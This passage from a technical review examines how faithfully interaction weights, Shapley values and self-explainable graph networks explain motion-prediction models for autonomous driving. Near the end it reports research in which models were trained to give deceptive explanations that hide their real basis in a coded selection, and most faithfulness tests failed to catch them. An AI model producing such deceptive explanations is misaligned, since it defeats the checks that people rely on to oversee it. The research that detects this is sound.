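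| nuScenes, Trajectron++Edge | 0.26 | 0.26 | −1.28 | −1.26 |
| SportVU, Trajectron++ | 4.86 | 6.62 | 5.99 | 6.77 |
| SportVU, Trajectron++Edge | 4.78 | 7.49 | 5.97 | 7.19 |

On the basketball data, removing the neighbours raised minADE by 36% for Trajectron++ and by 57% for the version with separate edges. On nuScenes, the stronger version almost halved the error without using the neighbours any more than before. A predictor can evidently become much more accurate while its edges between road users still contribute almost nothing to that accuracy.

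Makansi and colleagues conclude that the models can learn interactions but that the common benchmarks do little to encourage this. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suspected the same of nuScenes. The control with random intruders strengthens the case, because the real neighbours did no better than the intruders even though the score favours them by using the best real neighbour in each scene.

The method could understate neighbours' importance in two ways. Replacing a moving car's past with a stationary one is a drastic change, so the past is bound to get a large value, which makes the neighbours' values look small by comparison. The score is also an average over scenes, so a pedestrian could have mattered greatly in a particular scene even if the score is near zero.

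Makansi and colleagues caution that a neighbour may have influenced the driver even if its Shapley value is zero, because the model may not have learned to use that influence. If we already know that the influence existed, a zero points to a failure of the model.

### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost and colleagues examined newer predictors and reached a different diagnosis. They calculated each neighbour's contribution to the NLL and called those that lowered it Super Agents and the rest Confounding Agents. They then ran each predictor with all the neighbours, with only the helpful ones and with none. QEANet and LAformer used nuScenes, while MTR and EDA used a fifth of the Waymo training data and scenes with at most 24 agents. BeTop, which predicts two road users jointly, used Waymo's interaction benchmark. All figures are minADE in metres:

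| Model | All neighbours | Only helpful ones | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet (ten modes) | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer (ten modes) | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

With only the helpful neighbours, QEANet's error (minADE) was 15.5 cm lower than with none. Adding the harmful ones raised it by 9.2 cm, so the net benefit of including neighbours was 6.3 cm, or about 6%. The harmful neighbours therefore undid 59% of the benefit for minADE, which is a more accurate description than Jost and colleagues' statement that the helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel out. For the NLL, they undid 67%.

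On Waymo, by contrast, neighbours lowered MTR's error by 19.3 cm, or 22%, and leaving out the supposedly harmful ones lowered it by only another 0.5 cm. That is much less than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 2.6 cm. EDA shows the same pattern. By this measure, harmful neighbours are a serious problem for the two nuScenes models and BeTop, but only a slight one for MTR and EDA.

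The difference could come from the data or from the models. nuScenes is much smaller, so predictors trained on it have fewer examples to learn from about which neighbours to ignore. Jost and colleagues found some support for this when they added QEANet's neighbours one at a time, from the most helpful to the most harmful. The error first fell and then rose, and the rise was much steeper in the validation scenes than in the training scenes. They take this as a sign of overfitting, which makes sense because training adjusts the model until the neighbours in those recordings reduce the error, including those that were there by coincidence.

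### Choosing with the answer in hand

Jost and colleagues identified the helpful neighbours by comparing the forecasts with the recorded future, then measured the error against that same future. They state that this is an after-the-fact analysis, but it means some of the improvement comes from the selection and would appear even if no neighbour were useful.

To see how much selection alone could reduce the error, suppose that a focal agent has ten neighbours and that each is equally likely to raise or lower the error by 2 cm. On average, the effects of all ten cancel out, so including them all does not improve accuracy. In any given scene, however, about five will happen to lower the error. Using the true trajectory to identify those five and keeping only them would reduce the error by about 10 cm, slightly more than the 9.2 cm gap observed for QEANet between all the neighbours and the selected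 ones.

The same objection applies to the curve that falls and then rises, because adding neighbours in order from most helpful to most harmful almost always produces this shape. The curve's depth and the difference between training and validation scenes are more informative.

This doesn't show that the whole gap is an artefact. Jost and colleagues selected neighbours by the NLL, so the improvement in minADE is somewhat more independent. MTR's gap is also tiny despite the same selection method, so using the true trajectory to select neighbours doesn't always produce a large gain. And selection cannot explain why QEANet did better with all its neighbours than with none, because neither run involved selecting neighbours.

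One could measure the effect of the selection by training two QEANet models, choosing the helpful neighbours with one and testing the other with only those neighbours. Any improvement that remained would reflect something about the scenes rather than how the first model's errors happened to fall. A random selection of equal size and the random intruder used by Makansi and colleagues would also be useful controls. If intruders counted as helpful about as often as real neighbours did, the "helpful" label would mean very little.

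### How far do the two studies conflict?

Both studies found that neighbours make little net difference to accuracy on nuScenes. Makansi and colleagues measured no difference in minADE, and Jost and colleagues measured an improvement of 6 to 7%. They disagree about why the difference is so small. Makansi and colleagues think the predictors don't use the neighbours, whereas Jost and colleagues think they do, but that the good and bad effects offset each other.

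Cancellation could explain why Trajectron++ has the same average error with and without neighbours, but it cannot easily explain the near-zero social interaction score. That score uses only the most helpful neighbour in each scene, so harmful neighbours cannot offset that neighbour's contribution. If Trajectron++ depended on its neighbours as QEANet does, its score should be clearly positive.

The studies most likely disagree because they tested different models. The predictors in the earlier study date from 2020, and the ones that Jost and colleagues tested are several years newer. Newer models apparently respond more to neighbouring agents. This does not always help, but on Waymo it clearly does. The conclusion that predictors ignore neighbouring agents was probably right about certain models on certain datasets, but it does not apply to MTR.

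Jost and colleagues found that agents humans had labelled as causal improved MTR's accuracy only slightly more often than chance would predict, while non-causal agents did so about as often as chance. They conclude that the model does not prioritise the relevant agents.

The same study's removal test suggests the opposite, since deleting the causal agents changed MTR's error far more than deleting the non-causal ones. The Shapley comparison counts whether each agent helped or harmed accuracy, while the removal test measures the size of the change in either direction. Together, the results suggest that MTR relies on roughly the right road users but often uses information about them incorrectly.

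### Five training runs, five sets of helpful neighbours

Training a neural network involves chance. The weights start from random values, and the examples arrive in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet from five different seeds. The resulting models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of only 1 cm in minADE. For each neighbour i, the researchers then calculated the share of the models that found it helpful:

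$$r_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}\big[\phi_{i,j} < 0\big]$$

Here $\phi_{i,j}$ is the neighbour's contribution to the NLL of model j, and a negative value means it helped. Most shares would be 0 or 1 if all the models had learned to use the same neighbours. If the signs of $\phi_{i,j}$ were independent across models and equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would match for only one neighbour in sixteen on average.

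The observed shares closely matched the random baseline. Whether a cyclist helped one model was a poor predictor of whether it helped another. But when the researchers ran a single trained model five times with different random choices, most neighbours were consistently helpful or consistently harmful.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which examines a popular family of Shapley value approximations, separates variation in explanations caused by the method's own sampling from variation caused by real differences between trained models. The consistent results within one QEANet model suggest that sampling noise is not the main cause of the variation between the five models. The models do differ in which neighbours improve their forecasts.

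Similar results are common outside driving. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) changed the seed, the order of the training examples and other settings, and found very little consistency in SHAP and Integrated Gradients explanations of deep networks. Support vector machines, an older, simpler kind of model, gave highly consistent explanations when only the seed or the order changed. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Networks with similar accuracy could give the same answer to the same input while apparently relying on different features. Random starting weights generally caused the most disagreement on tabular data, while on images the sources of randomness differed less in their effect.

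Still, the result for QEANet is limited evidence about edge importance, because the share $r_i$ ignores the size of each neighbour's contribution. If a distant parked car barely changes the NLL, the sign of that change may differ between models without any practical consequence. A scene with many such cars and one important pedestrian could show almost random agreement overall, even if all five models agreed about the pedestrian. Weighting each neighbour by the size of its contribution would show whether this is the case.

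A neighbouring agent may also shift two models' forecasts in the same direction but have opposite effects on their errors. Suppose that a car travelled 20 m, and that two models would both predict 22 m without a nearby pedestrian. With the pedestrian, one predicts 20.5 m and the other 17 m. The pedestrian therefore lowers the first model's error from 2 m to 0.5 m and raises the second's from 2 m to 3 m. By the measure that Jost and colleagues used, the two results disagree completely, although the pedestrian shortens the predicted distance in both models. Attention weights and edge masks could therefore be more stable across training runs than these Shapley values. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the comparison using contributions to the forecast instead of its error.

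If edge importances turn out to depend on the random seed, they can still be faithful, because two equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. A picture that highlights a parked car may be correct for one model and wrong for another trained from a different seed. It would then be a mistake to draw conclusions about traffic from the picture, for example that drivers at this junction pay attention to parked cars.

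An investigator who wants to know why a vehicle made a forecast needs the exact model version that was running at the time, because the explanation may differ for a retrained copy. A developer who corrects a model's dependence on parked cars has to check for it again after every retraining. If an approving body accepted a system on the basis of its explanations, the approval would strictly cover only the version it examined.

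Someone who wants to learn about traffic should look for what many models have in common. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about genetics. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then tried to recover those genes from a trained model. Shapley values that shared credit among correlated genes identified more of the 40 than values that credited only the genes the model used. A single model may rely more or less arbitrarily on one of several equally informative genes, just as a motion predictor may rely on one of several parked cars.

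### A contribution that ought to be zero

Nobody knows in advance how much a given neighbour should improve a forecast, so these values are hard to judge. Tang found a case in conditional behaviour prediction where the correct answer is known. In this task, a planner supplies a path that the autonomous vehicle might take, and the predictor forecasts how other road users would respond.

Developers usually train such a predictor on recordings, with the autonomous vehicle's actual future path as an additional input. But the other drivers in the recordings didn't know that path and could react only to what the vehicle had done so far. A model given the whole path can instead learn to infer the other drivers' behaviour from where the vehicle later went.

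Tang illustrates the danger by simulating two cars, each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car is travelling at 8 m/s, and the autonomous one is travelling at 5 m/s but then accelerates hard. In predictions conditioned on the autonomous car's future path, the human driver always gives way and the cars never collide. When Tang simulated the autonomous car simply carrying out this plan, the human driver sometimes did not give way, and braked much later when they did. A planner that relied on the prediction would therefore drive too aggressively.

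To look for the same fault in a real predictor, Tang divided the autonomous vehicle's six-second future into three equal parts and calculated how much each part improved Trajectron++'s forecast of other road users over the first two seconds. What the vehicle does after two seconds cannot affect anyone before then, so the second and third parts should contribute nothing. Tang compared the standard model with one in which the path could no longer influence the forecast through the channel that mixes information from all six seconds. Positive figures mean that the part improved the forecast:

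| Part of the vehicle's future | Average error, standard model | Average error, channel blocked | NLL, standard model | NLL, channel blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 s | 0.0148 | 0.0053 | 0.0636 | 0.0119 |
| 2 to 4 s | 0.0049 | 0.0000 | 0.0192 | 0.0000 |
| 4 to 6 s | 0.0044 | 0.0000 | 0.0179 | 0.0001 |

In the standard model, the two later parts accounted for 39% of the total improvement in average error and 37% of the improvement in NLL. The contributions are small on average but vary widely between recordings. Tang expects the bias to be visible mainly in highly interactive scenes, which are a small share of traffic.

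An accuracy benchmark would score models with this fault higher. The standard model improved the NLL by 13.4% over a model given no information about the vehicle's future, while the model with the blocked channel improved it by only 4.8%. Tang therefore proposes that benchmarks first require the later contributions to be close to zero, then compare accuracy only among the models that pass.

Like the studies of neighbours, Tang's test measures the error, so it needs the true future. Measuring the forecast itself would detect this fault more directly. Any dependence on the later parts of the planned path is wrong, even if it improves accuracy, and an average contribution of zero could hide the fact that those parts improve the forecast in some scenes and worsen it in others. One could change only the last four seconds of the planned path and check whether the forecast for the first two seconds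 changes.

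## Can training make interaction weights more faithful?

Tang changed the predictor to address an unwanted dependence, rather than only measuring the dependence. Other researchers have changed how a model uses its connections between road users to make forecasts more accurate, more robust or easier to explain. A forecast is robust here if it changes little when irrelevant agents disappear or the input contains noise. Neither robustness nor faithfulness guarantees the other, because weights can misrepresent what a robust model uses or accurately describe an erratic one.

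### Labels for going and yielding

An early approach was to give each edge a meaning that people can read. Lee, Marchetti-Bowick and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Interaction and Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving using Graph Neural Networks*, wrote a program that labels every ordered pair of vehicles from their recorded futures. The label is "ignoring" if the two paths don't cross, "going" if the first vehicle reaches the crossing point before the other, and "yielding" if it arrives after. Their network predicts a score for each label and has a separate learned function for each. The message along an edge is the sum of the three functions' outputs, weighted by the scores. Training minimises

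$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(l, \hat{l}) + \mathrm{MSE}(s, \hat{s})$$

where CE (cross-entropy) penalises the model for giving the correct label a low probability, and MSE is the squared error of the predicted motion. The researchers set α to 5 to train with the labels and to 0 to let the network find its own three edge types. They tested the models on five-second forecasts from a dataset of 68,878 vehicles:

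| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| No interactions | 2.051 m |
| Graph with a single edge type | 1.713 m |
| Three edge types, trained with labels | 1.611 m |
| Three edge types, trained without labels | 1.579 m |

These figures measure accuracy, which the labels made slightly worse. The labels also don't identify the edges that a forecast needs. When the researchers gave a model the correct labels and removed all the "ignoring" edges, its error rose from 1.638 m to 1.709 m. The labels don't show who reacted to whom either, because two cars that pass the same point four seconds apart count as "going" and "yielding" even if neither driver noticed the other.

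One experiment by Lee and colleagues bears on faithfulness. They set the edge types by hand in simple simulated scenes with two road users and found that the forecasts of the model trained with labels matched the meanings of those types. The predicted label therefore affects the forecast roughly as a reader would expect, at least in these scenes.

### A gate on each connection

Ahmadi and colleagues let the model learn which connections to use. Their predictor, CRiTIC, first encodes each agent separately. A "causal discovery network" then compares the agents and gives every ordered pair a gate value between 0 and 1. The gates modify the attention in a transformer based on MTR:

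$$\text{output} = (\Phi \odot A)\,V + \alpha\,\big(\Phi \odot (1-A)\big)\,N$$

Φ contains the attention weights, A the gates, V the agents' normalised messages and N random noise, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. During training, a closed gate replaces an agent's message with noise, so attending to that agent doesn't improve the prediction. A penalty keeps the share of open gates close to a small target, so only a small share of the messages gets through. After training, α is 0 and a threshold makes each gate fully open or fully closed.

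The discovery network is also trained on a reconstruction task. The program hides parts of some agents' encoded motion, and a small network reconstructs them from the agents that the gates connect them to. The idea comes from Granger causality, in which one series "causes" another if its past helps predict the second series better than the second's own past does alone. This is weaker than ordinary causation. If two drivers brake for the same red light and one brakes earlier, the first car's past helps predict the second's motion even if the second driver never looked at the first car.

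The table compares CRiTIC with MTR when both predict only the autonomous vehicle's motion. The last column gives the average absolute change in error when the agents that people labelled non-causal are deleted.

| Model | minADE | Change after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of gates open | 0.362 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of gates open | 0.389 m | 9.9% |

CRiTIC is more robust than MTR, but its error is 15% higher when 4% of the gates are open. On Waymo's standard test, where the models predict other road users too, the two are about equally accurate (0.603 m and 0.605 m). Since a model that ignored everyone would be perfectly robust, Ahmadi and colleagues recommend treating the share of open gates as a trade-off. They don't report what happens when the causal agents are removed, which would show whether CRiTIC has become more selective or just less responsive.

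They also tested the models on driving locations and situations absent from training. MTR's average error rose from 0.14 m on familiar data to 0.42 m on unfamiliar data, and CRiTIC's rose from 0.19 m to 0.39 m. CRiTIC's error rose 29% less, but more than half of that advantage comes from its larger error on the familiar data.

The gates are not a complete explanation, because an agent behind a closed gate can still affect the forecast in at least three ways. First, the softmax runs over all agents before the gates apply, so the agent still takes attention weight from the others, as it does when an edge mask is applied after the softmax. Second, the discovery network takes every agent as input, so one agent's presence can open or close the gates of others. Third, MTR's decoder also attends to the agents' vectors, and the published description of CRiTIC mentions gates only in the encoder.

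CRiTIC was more robust than the models it was compared with, even with all its gates open. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that training had already aligned the attention weights with the gates. If so, the robustness is a property of the whole trained network, not evidence that the gates show what a particular forecast depends on. One could test whether they do by deleting agents behind closed gates and checking whether the forecast changes.

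### Putting a price on information

Jost and colleagues wanted predictors to ignore the neighbours that made their forecasts worse, without needing human labels. They added a module called a conditional information bottleneck, which compresses what the model knows about the neighbours before combining it with the lanes. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, I(S; C \mid P) - I(Y; C \mid P)$$

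Here S is the information about the surrounding agents, C is the compressed version of S, P is the focal agent's own past, and Y is the future trajectory. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The bar means "given", so both terms measure only information beyond what the focal agent's past already provides.

The first term penalizes the module for all the information it keeps, and the second rewards it for keeping information that helps predict the future. If β is 0.5, keeping one bit about a neighbour is worthwhile only if it provides more than half a bit about the future. Information about a distant parked car should fall below this threshold. Information about a pedestrian on the crossing may also fall below it if the turning car has already begun to brake, because the car's own past then reveals most of what the pedestrian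 would add. The model could therefore learn to ignore the pedestrian even though the driver is braking for them.

The researchers repeated the deletions from the CausalAgents study with and without the bottleneck:

| Model | Change after deleting causal agents | Change after deleting non-causal agents |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% | 11.6% |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% |
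| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% | 14.8% |

The bottleneck made both models slightly less sensitive to non-causal agents, but also to causal ones. Without the bottleneck, deleting the causal agents affected MTR's predictions 4.9 times as much as deleting the non-causal ones. With it, the ratio was 5.0, so MTR became hardly any more selective. MTR's improvement of 1.1 percentage points on non-causal agents is also smaller than the standard deviation of 1.7 points between training runs without the bottleneck. The improvement for EDA is clearer.

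The bottleneck had a mixed effect on accuracy. It lowered minADE from 0.673 m to 0.664 m for MTR and from 0.654 m to 0.640 m for EDA, but raised it from 0.948 m to 0.985 m for LAformer and from 0.988 m to 1.018 m for BeTop. QEANet improved slightly, but about as much as it did when it received no neighbours, so the gain can't come from using neighbours better.

Jost and colleagues then rechecked which neighbours improved the forecasts of MTR models trained from different seeds. With the bottleneck, the helpful neighbours still varied widely between models, and causal agents were no more likely to help than before. However, the benefit from causal agents that helped all five models grew from about 0.5 to about 3 on the NLL scale. Jost and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck improves general robustness but doesn't help a model distinguish causal agents from non-causal ones. They didn't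 test whether any attention weight or edge score became more faithful.

### Leaving agents out during training

A cheaper way to make a model less dependent on irrelevant agents is to delete some of them at random while it trains. Roelofs and colleagues tried this with MultiPath++, dropping each eligible agent with a probability of 0.1. In one experiment, the eligible agents were all those the model didn't have to predict, or only the stationary ones among them. In another, they were the agents that people had labelled non-causal, in about 30,000 scenes taken from the validation data. The table shows how the models responded when all the non-causal agents were missing from the test scenes:

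| Agents dropped in training | minADE | Average change after deletion | Change relative to minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| Any that need no prediction | 0.948 m | 0.209 m | 22.0% |
| Stationary ones only | 0.819 m | 0.183 m | 22.3% |
| None (second experiment) | 0.395 m | 0.150 m | 38.0% |
| Labelled non-causal | 0.373 m | 0.138 m | 37.0% |

Dropping stationary agents improved accuracy and robustness without human labels. Dropping the labelled agents also improved both, but the change after deletion hardly fell relative to the error. The labels therefore did not bring the large gain one might expect. This doesn't show that labels are useless, because the two experiments used different models and training data.

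Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the training may help simply because it exposes the model to scenes like the altered ones in the test. If so, a more stable forecast doesn't necessarily mean that the model depends less on parked cars in ordinary traffic. The training could still be useful for checking explanations, because removal tests are hard to interpret when the model wasn't trained on scenes with agents missing. For example, retraining XHGP with random edges missing would make its fidelity scores easier to trust, even if the edge importances were no better.

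### Concentrating the attention

Kailas and colleagues are the only ones among these researchers who changed how attention is trained and then measured the faithfulness of explanations for moving agents. In their simulated robot teams, they added the entropy of the attention weights to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

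Entropy is highest when a robot divides its attention equally. It is 1.61 for five weights of 0.2, but 0.46 for one weight of 0.9 and four of 0.025. The extra term therefore rewards each robot for concentrating on a few sources of information, which can include its own observations.

With this term, attention weights overtook GNNExplainer on fidelity and also did best when the full output was compared with the output from the explanation alone. GNNExplainer's results were mixed. GraphMask's explanations became more sufficient but less necessary, so its overall fidelity did not improve. The robots mostly performed their tasks about as well as with ordinary training. For example, the success rate rose from 80% to 90% for five robots navigating without seeing each other and fell from 92% to 87% for three robots searching for a landmark.

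Part of the improvement comes from the test itself, which uses the attention weights as edge strengths in the explanation. If a robot gives one source a weight of 1 and the rest 0, keeping the edges in proportion to their weights changes nothing, so the explanation is automatically sufficient. Kailas and colleagues show mathematically only that concentrated weights make the explanation differ more from the remainder of the graph. They don't show that the outputs will differ in the same way.

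Still, part of the improvement is real. A network that uses only one message is easier to describe than one that blends five, and a weight of 0 rules out a direct message in that layer. But concentrated attention might make the model a worse predictor, which matters for driving. If two pedestrians are side by side on a crossing, the term rewards the model for attending to only one of them. The weights might then be perfectly faithful, but the forecast could fail if the perception system lost track of that pedestrian.

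The robots also have a single attention layer, whereas XHGP has two rounds of message passing and a route that bypasses the neighbours. The number of road users around a car changes constantly, which may also cause problems. When Kailas and colleagues tested trained robots in larger teams, attention lost its clear lead over GNNExplainer.

### Predicting only from selected edges

A stronger option is to build the explanation into the forecast. In a self-explainable graph network, a selector scores the edges or nodes and keeps a small subgraph, and a second network predicts from that subgraph alone. For a trajectory predictor, the selector might keep six of a scene's hundred edges, and the forecast would then seem to depend on those six by construction.

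There is a good theoretical reason to train interaction weights to be more faithful. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that perfectly faithful explanations are uninformative for ordinary graph networks that never map different inputs to the same output. Networks with a separate selector can avoid this problem. But Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) checked several of these networks in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* and found limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness.

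One weakness is that the selected nodes can carry information about the dropped ones. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues point out that the features passed to the second network are derived from the original ones but may differ from them. Suppose the selector runs a round of message passing before choosing nodes. A parked car's vector then includes information about a nearby pedestrian. If the selector keeps the car and drops the pedestrian, the second network can still predict a stop because of the pedestrian, even though the explanation shows only the car. Giving the second network the original features prevents this.

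The dropped edges must also have a weight of exactly zero. Many of these models give edges scores between 0 and 1 instead of deleting them, so an edge with a low score can still pass on a strong message.

### When the selection is the message

Even with unmixed features and exact zeros, an explanation can be unfaithful, because the selector has seen the whole graph and can encode the answer in what it keeps. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs of red and blue nodes, where the task is to predict whether there are more blue ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The selector counts the red and blue nodes, then keeps the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The second network only has to learn that violet means "more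 blue". The model is always right, but its explanation never contains a red or blue node.

Researchers proved that five published designs can reach the best possible accuracy while giving unfaithful explanations, and then trained three models to do this on purpose. In one test, a model classified the sentiment of sentences while highlighting little except a comma or a full stop. It was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 84.0% after normal training. The study also found that such explanations can arise without any manipulation.

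Common faithfulness tests often failed to detect the deceptive explanations. On a dataset of molecules, Fidelity+ rejected only 4 to 5% of them, depending on the model. A sufficiency test that replaces the rest of the graph with parts of another one rejected 99% on the molecules but only 7 to 14% on the sentences. A new test that combines several kinds of change to the rest of the graph rejected 94 to 97% on the molecules and 49 to 62% on the sentences.

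These results are for classification, where the code only has to convey a class. A trajectory contains more information, but a selector that can keep or drop each of 20 edges can produce about a million patterns. Lane segments and the focal agent are present in almost every scene, so they could play the role of the green and violet nodes. For example, a selector might detect a pedestrian, keep a particular lane edge as a signal to stop, and leave the pedestrian out of the explanation.

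### Rerunning a model on its own explanation

If a subgraph contains everything the model needed, giving the model only that subgraph should produce the same explanation. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, show that it often doesn't. They ran four kinds of self-explainable network on a graph, weakened each edge according to its score, and ran the same network again. In all four, some scores changed, mostly on edges outside the known correct explanation.

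The cause is message passing. The selector computes an edge's score from the vectors of the nodes it connects, and those vectors depend on the surrounding edges. In a traffic scene, weakening the pedestrian's edge to a parked car would change the car's vector, which could change the score of the car's edge to the focal agent. Tai and colleagues propose that the network learns a stable signal for edges it clearly needs or clearly doesn't need, and that the scores of the others depend mainly on their surroundings. When they made the size penalty very strong in one model, accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%, and even the important edges' scores began to vary with their surroundings.

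They use the instability to correct the scores. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ in the first run and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, the new score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big)$$

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that falls from 0.9 to 0.3 ends up at 0.36, while one that goes from 0.70 to 0.68 keeps almost its whole score. This adds only 4 to 6% to the computing time. It brought the scores closer to the known explanations in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points. But that is a measure of plausibility. The results for Fidelity− were mixed, and in one case it rose from 0.37% to 1.22%, which is worse. An edge with an unstable score may still have influenced the original prediction, in which case lowering its score makes the explanation tidier but less faithful.

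A related method trains the network to be consistent. Tai et al. (2026) report in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that this improves several measures of explanation quality without changing the network's design. But consistency doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A selector that always kept the nearest car would choose the same car on every run, whether or not the car affected the forecast. In the example with coloured nodes, rerunning the selector on a lone node would expose the code only if that node was violet, because the selector would count no blue nodes and try to select green either way.

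The seed problem that Jost and colleagues found in motion predictors also affects these networks. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that models trained from different seeds give inconsistent explanations, which they attribute to limits on explanation size that are too weak to remove redundant edges. Combining the explanations of several models helps, but using five models adds about 400% to the computation. Tightening the limits instead is risky because it can push a network towards using its selection of edges as a code.

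None of these studies of self-explainable networks used a motion predictor. A version for driving could make hidden codes harder to learn by scoring each edge only from the past motion of the two road users it connects. But the selector would then choose edges less well, because it would lack information about the rest of the scene. For example, an oncoming car may matter only because a parked van blocks half the road, and a score based on one pair of road users could not take that into account.
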